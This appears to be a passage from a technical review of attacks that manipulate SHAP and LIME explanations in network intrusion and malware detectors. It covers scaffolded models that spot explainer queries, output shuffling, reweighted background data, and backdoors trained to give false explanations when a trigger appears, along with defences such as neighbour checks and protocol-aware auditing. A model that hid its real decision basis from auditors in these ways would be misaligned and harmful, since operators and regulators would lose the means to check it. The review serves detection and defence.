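The linear formula helps explain this example because logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, where SHAP's explainer for linear models usually works. The attack aimed mainly to reduce the attribution of Subsystem, a categorical feature, but could change only numerical features. In a linear model, Subsystem's attribution depends only on its own value, so no search could have reduced it. For a numerical feature, the formula directly gives the value that produces any desired attribution $\phi_i^*$, namely $\bar x_i+\phi_i^*/w_i$.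 The search left the ranks almost unchanged, so it either failed to find these values or had to trade them off against its other goals. This failure is therefore weak evidence that the attributions were hard to move. The formula also suggests why the altered values were unrealistic, because in a linear model a large change in an attribution requires a large change in the feature.

### Why the success rates differ so much

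Chance does not explain the gap. Zero successes in 50 samples would be unlikely if the true success rate were above 6%, and practically impossible if it were 97.5%. The gap could instead come from the original attack, the reimplementation or the data.

The reimplementation is the least tested of the three. Mia and Pritom did not run their version on Drebin. A rate near 97.5% there would have shown that the code works and that the new data are harder, while a rate near zero would have pointed to an error in the rebuilt code or in the original claim. Without that test, a mistake in one step of the optimisation cannot be distinguished from a method that does not generalise. Their rule for counting successes may also differ from the original.

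The number and type of features may matter more than the tabular format, since Drebin is tabular too. In its original form, Drebin describes an app with many thousands of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. In both cases, an attacker can spread a change over many inputs so that the effects on the verdict cancel out while the effects on the explanation add up. In Mia and Pritom's data, the attacker could adjust only 28 features for malware, nine for phishing, five for intrusions and three for the shops.

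The attack did best on the shops, which had the fewest adjustable features, and worst on malware, which had the most. This suggests that the number of adjustable features did not determine how well the attack worked, although four dubious successes are weak evidence.

Mia and Pritom also removed features whose correlation with another exceeded 0.35. Operational detectors, by contrast, often use dozens of overlapping statistics, such as total bytes, mean packet length and bytes per second. When two features carry nearly the same information, either can receive the credit for a prediction, and a small change may shift it from one to the other. Removing the overlap prevents this. A network with a single hidden layer may also have smoother decision boundaries than the deep image classifiers on which such attacks work well. Both choices probably made the explanations harder to manipulate than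 those of a large production model.

The 97.5% figure should not be applied to network flows, and the 0% figure does not show that flow explanations are safe. The second failure, with a different search method and explainer, makes it somewhat more likely that these datasets resist the attack. But that search ran for only 20 iterations on the deep models, and its main example had a partly impossible target.

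This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Rajhans and Khawarey. They changed every feature, summed how much all the attributions moved, and divided by the maximum, while Mia and Pritom changed only a few features and compared how the features ranked. Attributions can change considerably without changing the ranking.

Both input-only attacks that Mia and Pritom tested would be even harder to use on a network. The one successful example they show gives a web domain a fractional length, which no real domain can have. In the intrusion data, they added a yes-or-no feature for whether any login had failed, alongside the existing count of failed logins. Their attacks could change the count without changing the flag, so a record might have no failed logins but a flag that indicates some. If optimising one flow takes 27 minutes, the attacker has to do it in advance, against a substitute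 model, without knowing how the other side of the connection will reply.

### When the verdict flips as well

In *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), Munilla and Khammas measured how many of the ten most important features stay in the top ten after an attack, which is closer to what an analyst sees. They altered 100 records from each of three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices, using DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change needed to move an input across the decision boundary. They explained each record with both SHAP and LIME before and after the attack.

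LIME's top-ten lists changed less than SHAP's. On BoT-IoT, an average of 85% of the entries in LIME's list remained, compared with 45% for SHAP. The figures were 85% and 80% on Edge-IIoT, and 43% and 32% on N-BaIoT.

These percentages depend heavily on the number of features. N-BaIoT has 115, so two random lists of ten would share about 9% of their entries on average, and even SHAP's 32% is well above chance. With only 20 features, they would share half. Both explainers in this study also rely on sampling. The journal version specifies a SHAP explainer that estimates its values from a sample of feature groups, with the training data reduced to ten representative points as background. Two runs on the same unaltered record can therefore give different lists, and some of the measured change may come from this sampling.

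DeepFool is designed to flip the model's verdict. When it succeeds, a faithful explanation should usually change too, so LIME's stable lists may mean that its explanations do not reflect the model's behavior. Other tests by Munilla and Khammas also suggest this. On BoT-IoT, LIME's top features seldom matched the ones DeepFool had altered, while SHAP's matched more often. When they added a meaningless feature to the data before training, LIME moved it to the top of the list after the attack in the examples shown. Their conclusions are inconsistent, because they state that SHAP changed less in all three of their robustness tests but also report that LIME kept more of its top ten features on every dataset.

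The results are also hard to sort by outcome. Munilla and Khammas mention that the verdict rarely flipped on Edge-IIoT, although DeepFool is supposed to flip it every time. The high overlap there may come largely from records whose verdict never changed. Separate averages for flipped and unflipped records would have shown how far explanations drift when the verdict stays the same, a figure missing from the other two experiments.

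If a detector explains only its alerts, the analyst sees neither list when DeepFool alters an attack flow so that the detector classifies it as benign. The overlap between the lists matters when a change makes one type of attack look like another or turns a harmless flow into an alert, because the analyst then gets an explanation and has to act on it.

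## Models that answer the explainer's test queries differently

The attacks that succeeded in Mia and Pritom's tests gave the attacker control of the model or of the explainer's data. The best known is the scaffolding attack. LIME and SHAP compute attributions from the model's scores on artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that recognise those inputs and score them by a different rule.

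### How a scaffold hides a feature

A scaffolded model has three parts. The real model $f$ makes its decisions on a basis that the attacker wants to hide. The harmless substitute $\psi$ relies on some innocuous feature. A classifier, the query spotter, chooses between them:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks genuine}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks artificial.}\end{cases}$$

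To train the spotter, the attacker takes a sample of real records and alters copies of them as the explainer would. Slack and colleagues added random noise to every feature for LIME, and replaced a random subset of the features with background values for SHAP. They labelled the originals genuine and the altered copies artificial, except for copies that matched a real record, and trained an ordinary random forest to tell the two apart. The attacker needs sample data and must know roughly how the explainer alters inputs, but doesn't need access to the explainer.

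In the two-feature example, SHAP gave 0.60 to failed logins ($F$) and 0.20 to bytes sent ($B$). Suppose the vendor of that detector adds a substitute that depends only on $B$, scoring 0.10 without it and 0.90 with it. Suppose also that the spotter recognises every masked query, meaning any input in which SHAP has replaced at least one value.

| Features known | Score from the real model alone | Score from the scaffolded model |
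|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $F$ only | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| $B$ only | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Learning $F$ no longer changes the score, so its attribution falls from 0.60 to 0. Learning $B$ always raises the score by 0.80, so its attribution rises from 0.20 to 0.80. The flow's final score stays at 0.90 because the complete flow is a genuine input, which the real model scores. The analyst sees an alert about a large transfer with no sign of password guessing, and may well mistake it for a backup.

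The spotter doesn't have to be perfect. SHAP averages the scores of many composites, so if the spotter recognises a fraction $q$ of the masked queries, failed logins receive $0.60\,(1-q)$ and bytes receive $0.20+0.60\,q$. Bytes rank first when $q$ exceeds one third.

The choice of substitute matters more, because the scaffold hides a feature completely only on flows where the substitute and the real model agree. Another flow has many failed logins but an ordinary number of bytes. The real model scores it at 0.60, while the substitute scores every masked version at 0.10. SHAP's attributions must still add up to the difference of 0.50, and since neither feature alone accounts for it, each receives 0.25. Failed logins are therefore tied for the largest attribution again.

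### How well the disguise worked

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets from criminal justice and lending, with real models that decided purely on race or gender. Against LIME, the scaffold made the substitute's feature rank first instead of race or gender in 100% of test records on two datasets and 91% on the third. Against SHAP, it succeeded in 84% of records from COMPAS (a dataset on reoffending), 100% from a dataset on crime in US communities, and 85% from German credit data. When the substitute used two features instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for the crime data. They attribute this to the rule that SHAP's attributions must sum to a fixed total for each prediction, which spreads the credit over several features.

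The disguise also changed some verdicts. The scaffold built for LIME agreed with the real model on every test record, but the one built for SHAP agreed on only 91% of COMPAS records, 80% of credit records and 75% of crime records. The spotter presumably misclassified the other records as queries and sent them to a substitute that did not use the real decision rule. An intrusion detector whose verdicts changed on a tenth of its traffic would probably fail an acceptance test. An attacker could reduce the disagreement by choosing a substitute that resembles the real model more closely.

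Slack and colleagues also varied the quality of the spotter on COMPAS, measuring it with the F1 score, which combines the share of queries it recognises with the share of its flags that are correct. LIME kept exposing the feature until the F1 score was high, then failed almost completely above 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but only a very accurate spotter hid the feature entirely. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reran the experiment with the original code and found nearly the same curves, with LIME failing sharply above 0.75 and SHAP gradually from about 0.5. The two-feature arithmetic gives a similar starting point, since a spotter that recognises a third of the queries and never flags a genuine record has an F1 score of 0.5.

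Changing the explainer's settings did not help the defender much. The attack on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed the neighbourhood width or the distance measure. The attack on SHAP, built for 10 background records, also worked with 5 or 15, and worked even better with a background of zeros. Switching explainers had more effect, since a scaffold built for LIME failed against SHAP and one built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

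That suggests running both explainers and comparing the results. Chauhan and colleagues combine them by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, and report that the product identified the hidden feature more reliably than either method over a wider range of spotter accuracy. They tested it only with spotters built for LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledge that a fair comparison needs one built for the combination. Multiplication is also an odd choice, because an attacker who reduces the feature's value to zero in one explanation makes the product zero too.

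### Scaffolds in intrusion detection

Mia and Pritom trained a spotter on both LIME and SHAP queries, which let a single scaffold fool both explainers. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that a model has not been scaffolded. Their substitute was more realistic than the one in the original attack because it used every feature except the hidden one. The scaffolded models were about as accurate as the originals on all four datasets.

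They report that the attack hid the chosen feature in every combination of dataset and model. One example is a neural network that detects fraudulent online shops. Before the attack, LIME always ranked the feature third, and SHAP ranked it first for about 60% of the records. After the attack, the feature was absent from LIME's top five and appeared only at lower ranks in SHAP's.

The result for network intrusions is harder to interpret. Mia and Pritom report that the spotter flagged 256 of 2,670 test records, which they give as 8.81%, but the correct figure is 9.6%. The size of the test set is also puzzling, because they set aside 20% of each dataset for testing, which would be about 1,907 of the 9,537 intrusion records. They expect the attack to become more effective as the share of flagged records grows. But if these were genuine test records, as the description implies, flagging more of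 them would mainly send more real traffic to the substitute. The attack hides the feature by recognizing the explainer's queries, and they do not report how often it does so.

The hidden feature in that dataset was the failed-login flag, but the count of failed logins remained among the inputs, so an analyst could still find the evidence in the explanation under the count. This overlap also helps explain why accuracy barely fell, since a substitute without the flag can recover it from the count. To disguise password guessing, an attacker would have to hide both features, and the substitute's outputs would then differ from the real model's more often.

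Senevirathna, Siniarski and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Post-Hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection*, also applied scaffolding to network traffic. Their scaffold reduced the attribution of the service a connection uses and raised that of an unrelated feature. In their scenario, a malicious agent adds the scaffold to the detector before deployment. The detector then restricts a competitor's service and favours affiliated ones, while auditors, operators and regulators see innocent reasons for its decisions.

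Live traffic would make any of these scaffolds harder to maintain. The attacker trains the spotter on older traffic, so when an organisation adopts a new service, the spotter may misclassify its genuine flows as artificial. The substitute then scores them, and the detector's verdicts change. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) similarly argues that a scaffold may stop working on new data, and proposes an attack that does not depend on recognising queries.

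### Shuffled scores

In an output shuffling attack, a wrapper takes the base model's scores for a batch of records and reassigns them in an order that depends on a sensitive feature, which the base model itself does not use. Suppose four flows have scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and a favoured customer sent the first. In the most aggressive version, dominance, the favoured flow receives the lowest score and the others move up to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.50, there are still two alerts, but the flow that originally scored 0.20 now raises one instead of the favoured flow.

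The average score is 0.45 before and after. SHAP's values $v(S)$ are averages, and Yuan and Dasgupta use this to prove that the Shapley value of the sensitive feature is zero, because reordering a set of scores leaves its average unchanged. The proof treats the batch as a whole, where one record's gain offsets another's loss. Software that estimates attributions record by record can still detect the shuffle. For a linear model and SHAP's linear explainer, Yuan and Dasgupta show that the sensitive feature receives exactly the change in the record's score,

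$$\phi_p(x)=f'(x)-f(x),$$

where $f'$ is the shuffled model. The further a score moves, the more visible the feature becomes.

Mia and Pritom's results fit this formula. On phishing data, SHAP ranked a site's HTTPS status second among the features of an XGBoost model that used it, with a mean absolute value of 0.1. The mildest version of the attack, which swaps the scores of neighbours in the sorted list, moved the feature to last place, with a value near zero. When they shuffled more aggressively, either by dominance or by a random mixing that favours one group, SHAP revealed the feature. The mildest version succeeded on every dataset and model they tested.

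That success may be less significant than it seems, because the comparison is between a model that uses the HTTPS feature and one that uses it only for the swaps. In a list of thousands of records, neighbours usually have almost the same score, so most swaps change very little, and an attribution near zero is probably roughly correct. Mia and Pritom recommend using several explainers as a defence, but they got similar results when they also tried SHAP's kernel explainer and LIME.

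Shuffling also needs a batch of flows, because a detector that scores each flow as it arrives has no other scores to swap. The attack therefore suits systems that process stored traffic or rank alerts in a queue.

### Selected background records

An attacker who controls only the explainer's background data can manipulate the explanations without changing the model. Mia and Pritom used the method of Laberge and colleagues, which weights the background records unequally to shrink a chosen feature's average attribution. A penalty keeps the reweighted records close to the original distribution, which makes the manipulation hard to notice.

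The effect was strongest with SHAP's explainers for linear models and neural networks. With the tree and kernel explainers, the chosen feature's importance stayed about the same while other features' importance changed unpredictably. With logistic regression on the intrusion data, the importance of the failed-login flag fell by 200%, reversing its sign.

An average attribution that reverses sign may have changed only slightly. In a linear model, a feature's average attribution over a test set is its weight $w$ times its test average minus its background average, or $w(\text{test average} - \text{background average})$. About 83% of the intrusion records have the flag set. If the test average is 0.84 and the background average is 0.82, the average attribution is $0.02\,w$. If the attacker raises the background average to 0.86, it becomes $-0.02\,w$, a fall of 200%. For a single flow with the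 flag set, the attribution would fall only from $0.18\,w$ to $0.14\,w$. The attack can therefore mislead an auditor who looks at global importance but have little effect on the explanation of an individual alert.

Laberge and colleagues proposed that the auditor check for manipulation with a statistical test of whether the model's average score on the supplied background records differs from its average score on randomly drawn records. For this test, the auditor needs the original data and the background records that the explainer actually used.

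### Who could mount these attacks

Slack and colleagues assume the attacker is a company that needs approval for a model, which a regulator or customer examines by submitting queries. In intrusion detection, the corresponding attacker is a vendor. An employee who can replace the model file has the same power, as does a service that hosts someone else's model, which is the case Yuan and Dasgupta consider. Mia and Pritom assign all three attacks to a dishonest auditor, who could wrap the model or select the background data before reporting on it.

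An outside intruder rarely has any of this access. An intruder who had broken into the vendor's update system could install a scaffold, but it would be simpler to install a model that ignores the intruder's traffic, which would also leave no alert to explain.

If explanations accompany only alerts, a scaffold's false attributions don't help a vendor who wants certain traffic to pass unnoticed in daily operation. They help during an audit that also explains a sample of benign verdicts. In daily operation, a scaffold is more useful for giving alerts false reasons, as in the scenario where the detector restricts a competitor's service.

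The attack also assumes that the defender can only query the model. An operator who has the model file can see that it contains a spotter and a second model, or can require a plain tree ensemble, which TreeSHAP can explain from its branches. Requiring a plain ensemble would not rule out one trained to imitate a scaffold, but the attacker would have to build it.

### Looking for contradictory scores

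A scaffolded model applies one decision rule to real records and another to the explainer's test queries, so a defender can look for conflicts between them. Senevirathna and colleagues propose that the auditor submit real and altered records separately and measure the statistical distance between the two sets of outputs. They had not yet found a way to set a threshold for flagging a model, and some distance is normal even without scaffolding, since altered records differ from real ones.

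Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare the model's verdict on each query with its verdicts on similar real records. The auditor collects real records, obtains the model's verdicts on them, and finds each query's nearest neighbours among them. A verdict that disagrees with the neighbours' verdicts counts as abnormal. In the two-feature example, a query that keeps the many failed logins but has an ordinary byte count resembles real password-guessing flows. The real model scores those flows at 0.60, while the substitute scores the query at 0.10, so the verdicts differ at a threshold of 0.50.

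If such contradictions are more common among the explainer's queries than among real records, the auditor concludes that the model is scaffolded. Flagging individual queries also lets the auditor correct the explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer report that this exposed the hidden features on real data for both LIME and SHAP. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs reference records near each query. If password guessing is rare in the auditor's sample, the nearest neighbours may be ordinary flows, which would make the substitute's benign score look normal.

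Other defences change the explainer so that its queries resemble real data. Carmichael and Scheirer discuss Neighborhood SHAP, which uses reference records near the input, and a constrained version of LIME that mitigates scaffolding but requires an expert to write the constraints. Constraints are easier to write for network traffic than for most data, because protocols already define many of the rules.

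### Restricting queries to states that obey the protocol

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) uses four types of rule. Each feature must have a permitted value, so a duration cannot be negative. Related statistics must be in order, so the maximum packet length is at least the mean, and the mean is at least the minimum. Fields that belong to one protocol must be zero under another, so a UDP flow has no TCP flags. Derived fields must match their sources, so a stored range equals the maximum minus the minimum.

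Their theorem states when such rules protect an explanation. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of records that satisfy all the rules, $E$ an explainer, $x$ the record to explain and $\omega$ the explainer's random draws. $Q_E(f,x;\omega)$ is the set of all the inputs on which $E$ consults the model $f$. For any second model $g$,

$$Q_E(f,x;\omega)\subseteq\mathcal V\ \text{ and }\ f=g\text{ on }\mathcal V\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E(f,x;\omega)=E(g,x;\omega).$$

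If the explainer queries only records in the valid set $\mathcal V$, it gives the same explanation for any two models that return the same scores on $\mathcal V$, however much they differ elsewhere. The first query depends only on $x$ and $\omega$, so it is the same for both models, and both return the same score because the query lies in $\mathcal V$. Each later query depends only on $x$, $\omega$ and the scores so far, so by induction the queries and scores remain the same. The explainer therefore stops with the same information in both runs and produces the same explanation.

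Let $g$ be the real model and $f$ the scaffold around it. If the scaffold switches to its substitute only on records that break a rule, it receives the same explanation as the real model would, so it hides nothing. The theorem doesn't imply that this explanation is good. For explainers that use gradients, "$f=g$" must cover gradients as well as scores, because equal scores don't guarantee equal gradients.

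The condition on the queries is strict. For a randomized explainer, El-Mahmoud and colleagues show that the probability that the two explanations differ is at most the probability that a run includes at least one invalid query. If one altered copy in a thousand broke a rule, a LIME run with 5,000 copies would have a 99.3% chance of including one, and the bound would be useless. A single invalid copy would hardly change LIME's attributions, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

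The method fully applies its rules to only two explainers, LIME and KernelSHAP. For LIME, it picks a protocol, draws the discrete features from training records with that protocol and adds noise to the continuous ones. It then repairs any violations before the model scores the result. For KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works from a sample of feature groups, it repairs each composite of the flow and a benign background record. It gives TreeSHAP and the version of SHAP for neural networks benign background data but makes no repairs. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT start from a real training record near the decision boundary instead of from zero, but the method does not check every point at which they evaluate the model. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often any of the explainers still breaks a rule.

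Repair also changes what an attribution means. If a composite takes its protocol from a UDP background record, the repair sets the TCP flags to zero even when the SHAP sample should have kept them. The protocol then receives some of the credit that belonged to the flags.

### What the repairs changed

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard and protocol-aware explainers on four intrusion datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. To test repeatability, they explained the same record several times and divided the number of top features shared by two explanations by the number that appear in either. Each cell gives LIME's value before and after the change.

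| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

With protocol-aware LIME, mean repeatability fell from 1.0 to 0.575 in the six settings where standard LIME was perfectly repeatable, and rose from 0.31 to 0.58 in the other six. El-Mahmoud and colleagues present the fall as variability that the standard method had concealed. Protocol-aware LIME was thus about equally repeatable on both pairs of datasets. Standard LIME had perfect scores for all three models on two datasets and low scores on the other two, which looks more like a difference in set-up, such as a fixed random seed, than a property of the traffic. The paper does not report the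 seeds. A value of 0.575 is also rather low for an analyst, since two runs on the same alert would share about seven features if each list had ten.

Measured faithfulness also changed. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with their average values and correlated the fall in the score with the size of the attributions. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons, four of them from positive to negative, including a fall from 0.49 to −0.30 for the neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. A negative value means features with larger attributions tended to matter less to the score.

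This apparent evidence against protocol-aware LIME comes from a test with the same flaw that the rules were supposed to remove. Replacing a few features with averages can produce a record that breaks the rules, so the model's scores on invalid inputs affect the measurement. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this, and their theorem extends to such tests, which are reliable only if their replacement records are valid too. The changes of sign show that the choice of queries matters, but the test can't show which version of LIME is better until somebody repeats it with valid replacements.

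The explanations also match poorly with the features known to matter for particular attacks. El-Mahmoud and colleagues listed six to eight relevant features for each attack type in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On average, the top 15 features from protocol-aware LIME on the neural network included only 6.4% of them. A random list of 15 would include almost a fifth, since the dataset has roughly 80 features. In its best case, protocol-aware SHAP recovered 63% of the relevant features, for a random forest and password guessing over SSH, a remote-login protocol.

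They also attacked the neural network with FGSM and PGD, the two gradient methods from the previous section, and then repaired the altered records. With each feature changed by at most 0.1, the repair reduced the share of correctly classified records that the attack flipped from 63.7% to 51.5% for FGSM and from 74.6% to 58.8% for PGD. This fall of 12 to 16 percentage points mostly reflects how much of the attacks' success came from impossible records. It is weaker evidence that repair works as a defence, because a sensor derives its records from real packets, so a real attacker's flow should already satisfy the rules and need no repair. The remaining 51.5% and 58.8% don't estimate how often the attacks would succeed on live traffic either, since a record can satisfy the rules even when no attacker could produce it.

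After FGSM and repair, the attributions of protocol-aware DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients stayed closest to the originals. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, averaged 0.452 and 0.413 over the range of attack sizes, against −0.023 and 0.212 for the standard versions. With protocol awareness, similarity fell from 0.221 to 0.123 for SHAP and from 0.153 to 0.132 for LIME. The improvement is therefore confined to the explainers that scaffolding was not designed to fool. LIME and SHAP, which scaffolding targets, also take much longer per alert.

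### Queries that obey every rule

None of these experiments included a scaffolded model, so only the theorem supports the claim that the defence works against scaffolding. The theorem holds only if the scaffold behaves like the real model on all valid records, and an attacker has no reason to meet that condition. A valid query can still be atypical enough for the scaffold to recognise that it came from the explainer.

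Both masked queries in the two-feature example are of this kind. A flow can have many failed logins and few bytes, or no failed logins and many bytes, without breaking a protocol rule. If either combination is rare in real traffic, a spotter can learn to flag it. Dozens of features allow many more such combinations. Protocol-aware LIME draws each discrete feature separately, so it can pair a service and a connection state that each occur in TCP traffic but never occur together.

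El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish three requirements. A record may have to obey the rules, be typical of real traffic according to some statistical model, or be something that actual packets could produce. They enforce only the first and leave the other two to future work. Requiring typical records would make a spotter's task much harder, but it depends on a model of normal traffic that concept drift makes outdated and that has little data on rare attacks.

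They also leave adaptive attackers untested. Adapting a scaffold would take little effort, because the attacker already trains the spotter on queries generated with the explainer's own method. An attacker who knows the rules can use them to repair those training queries, then retrain the spotter. The defence would then depend on how well the new spotter separates repaired queries from real flows, and nobody has published that figure. For LIME, an F1 score below about 0.75 might protect the explanation. SHAP's explanations began to change at 0.45, so the score would have to fall much further to protect them.

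## Hidden triggers that replace the explanation

An operator who opens the model file can find a scaffold's query spotter and second model. An attacker can also store false explanations in the ordinary weights of a neural network, so that the file has the expected architecture and no extra parts. The network then behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022, revised 2023), Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger built such backdoors for image classifiers and an Android malware detector. Noppel's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), adds later results.

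Explanations tend to expose ordinary backdoors, which change only the verdict. The model has learned to rely on the trigger, so the explainer ranks it among the most important features. SentiNet, a defence for image classifiers, uses this clue. It cuts out the region that the explanation highlights, pastes it onto clean images and checks whether their verdicts change too. An attacker who also controls the explanation can remove the clue or replace it with a false one.

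### Training for a verdict and an explanation at once

The attacker starts with a well-trained model and trains it further on a mixture of clean records and copies that contain the trigger. For each record $x$ with label $y$, this training minimises

$$\mathcal L(x,y;\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{CE}(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,d\bigl(h_\theta(x),r_x\bigr).$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, penalises wrong verdicts. In the second term, $h_\theta(x)$ is the explanation that the model with weights $\theta$ currently produces, $r_x$ is the explanation the attacker wants, and $d$ measures the distance between them. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, weights the two terms against each other. For clean records, $y$ is the correct label and $r_x$ is the original model's explanation, so the training preserves both. For triggered copies, $y$ and $r_x$ depend on the attacker's goal.

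| Variant | Label for triggered copies | Explanation for triggered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling (verdict-preserving) | Correct label | Attacker's choice |
| Red herring (both change) | Attacker's choice | Attacker's choice |
| Full disguise (explanation-preserving) | Attacker's choice | The original model's explanation of the same record without the trigger |

The network can satisfy both terms because its score at one point does not determine how the score changes nearby. Suppose a flow has 9 failed logins ($F$) and 15 megabytes sent ($B$), and the detector scores it at 0.90. Near this flow, the model might compute $0.90+0.05\,(F-9)$ or $0.90+0.05\,(B-15)$. Both formulas give 0.90 for the flow itself, but a gradient-based explanation credits the failed logins in the first case and the bytes in the second. A backdoored network can learn the first behaviour for clean flows and the second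 for flows with the trigger.

The attacker has to know the explanation method, since it is part of the training objective. If the explanation is a gradient, training also requires that gradient's derivative. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, whose second derivative is zero because it consists of two straight pieces. Noppel and colleagues replace ReLU during training with a smooth approximation, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$ with $\beta=8$, and restore it afterwards. The method cannot be applied directly to random forests or XGBoost, which have no usable gradients.

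On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the trigger was a square covering 1.6% of the image. In the red-herring variant, at least 99.6% of triggered images were classified as the attacker intended, while accuracy on clean images stayed within about a percentage point of the original 91.9%. The fooling variant, which was supposed to preserve the model's verdicts, was less precise. With the simplest gradient explainer and one of the two distance measures, it reduced accuracy on triggered images to 81.6%.

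Full disguise defeated the defences that rely on explanations. Noppel trained a classifier on SentiNet's measurements to separate triggered inputs from clean ones. It was at least 99% accurate for ordinary backdoors but at most 65% accurate for disguised ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Februus, a related defence, repaints the highlighted region before the image reaches the model. It cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoor still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

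### Ten benign features for every malicious app

Full disguise is of little use for malware, because a "benign" verdict explained by malware features would look suspicious. Noppel and colleagues therefore tested the red-herring variant on the Android malware detector DREBIN. When an app contains the trigger, the backdoored model should classify it as benign and give the ten most common benign features as the explanation.

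The data consisted of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps. The training apps dated from 2014, and the test apps were newer, from 2015 and 2016. The detector was a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and the explainer used its gradients. Noppel and colleagues planted the backdoor with five more passes over the training data, repeated the attack ten times and averaged the results.

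They report the F1 score instead of accuracy because benign apps greatly outnumber malicious ones. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten runs.

| Measure | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Original model, with trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
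|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.679 | 0.672 ± 0.07 | 0.680 | 0.001 ± 0.00 |
| Precision | 0.659 | 0.574 ± 0.09 | 0.658 | 1.000 ± 0.00 |
| Recall | 0.700 | 0.810 ± 0.07 | 0.702 | 0.000 ± 0.00 |
| Attack success rate (malicious apps classified as benign) | – | – | – | 1.000 ± 0.00 |
| Overlap of top ten features with the original model's list | – | 0.883 ± 0.00 | – | – |
| Overlap of top ten features with the attacker's list | – | – | – | 0.999 ± 0.00 |

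The attack almost always produced both the verdict and the explanation that the attacker wanted. The original model missed about 30% of malicious apps that carried the trigger, while the backdoored model missed practically all of them.

Clean performance changed more than the nearly equal F1 scores suggest. For every 1,000 malicious apps, the original model's precision and recall imply about 700 detections and 360 false alarms, while the backdoored model's average figures imply about 810 detections and 600 false alarms. A buyer who compared only F1 scores would miss this two-thirds increase in false alarms. Higher recall and lower precision mean that the backdoored model flags more apps, so Noppel and colleagues cannot be right to attribute the change to the triggered malware labelled as benign, which they think makes the model favour benign verdicts.

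They also say the precision is 1.000 because the triggered test set contains no benign apps. But the original model's precision with the trigger is 0.658, which is possible only if it flagged some benign apps as malicious. It is therefore unclear which apps the triggered columns cover. This does not affect the success rate, which counts only malicious apps.

The overlap of 0.883 on clean apps means roughly nine of the top ten features stayed the same. A model retrained without tampering might also change one feature in ten, and Noppel and colleagues do not report how much such a model changes, so an operator could not treat a change of this size as a warning.

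In the example app, the clean explanation includes the permission to draw windows over other apps, a call that reads the phone's location from the mobile network, and a call that runs system commands. With the trigger, the list shares three of its ten features with the clean one and contains ordinary items such as internet access and the app's main entry point. Nearly any app has features like these, which makes the false list plausible. But every triggered app receives the same list, so an analyst who compared several could notice the repetition.

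As with a scaffold, a false explanation for a benign verdict matters only if the operator has some benign verdicts explained. If the detector explains only its alerts, the attacker would need the variant that keeps the alert but changes its explanation. The DREBIN experiment did not include that variant, which caused the most unintended changes to verdicts on images.

### Why an embedded address makes a reliable trigger

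DREBIN examines an app's files without running them and turns each network address it finds into a feature. The address does not have to exist, and the app never has to contact it, so an attacker can add addresses without changing what the app does. The same features then appear at every scan. Noppel and colleagues used the ten web addresses that occurred least often in the training data, which presumably keeps other apps from activating the backdoor by accident.

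Statistics from live traffic are much harder for an attacker to set in advance. Flow duration depends partly on the victim's replies, and total bytes may include those replies and any retransmitted packets. If the sensor splits a long conversation into several records, each record has its own totals. An attacker can therefore send the same data twice and get two different flow records, only one of which matches the trigger.

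The attacker could train the network to respond to a range of values instead of an exact one. A wider range tolerates more variation but also includes more ordinary traffic. On a network with a million flows a day, a range that contains 0.1% of normal flows would activate the backdoor about 1,000 times a day without any action by the attacker. Some of those flows would appear in the buyer's acceptance tests. Combining several features makes accidental activation rarer, but the attacker then has to produce the right value for all of them at once.

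Someone other than the sender can also add the trigger. Noppel considers attackers who tamper with the preprocessing software or the data collection hardware, and mentions an attack on the deployment pipeline that alters explanations based on a sample's source IP range. An address range varies less than a duration, but many outsiders could not use it as a trigger, because either the detector would have to take the address as an input or the attacker would already have to control the pipeline. Noppel's backdoor experiments do not include network traffic, so it is unknown how often a trigger would remain intact when packets are converted into a flow record.

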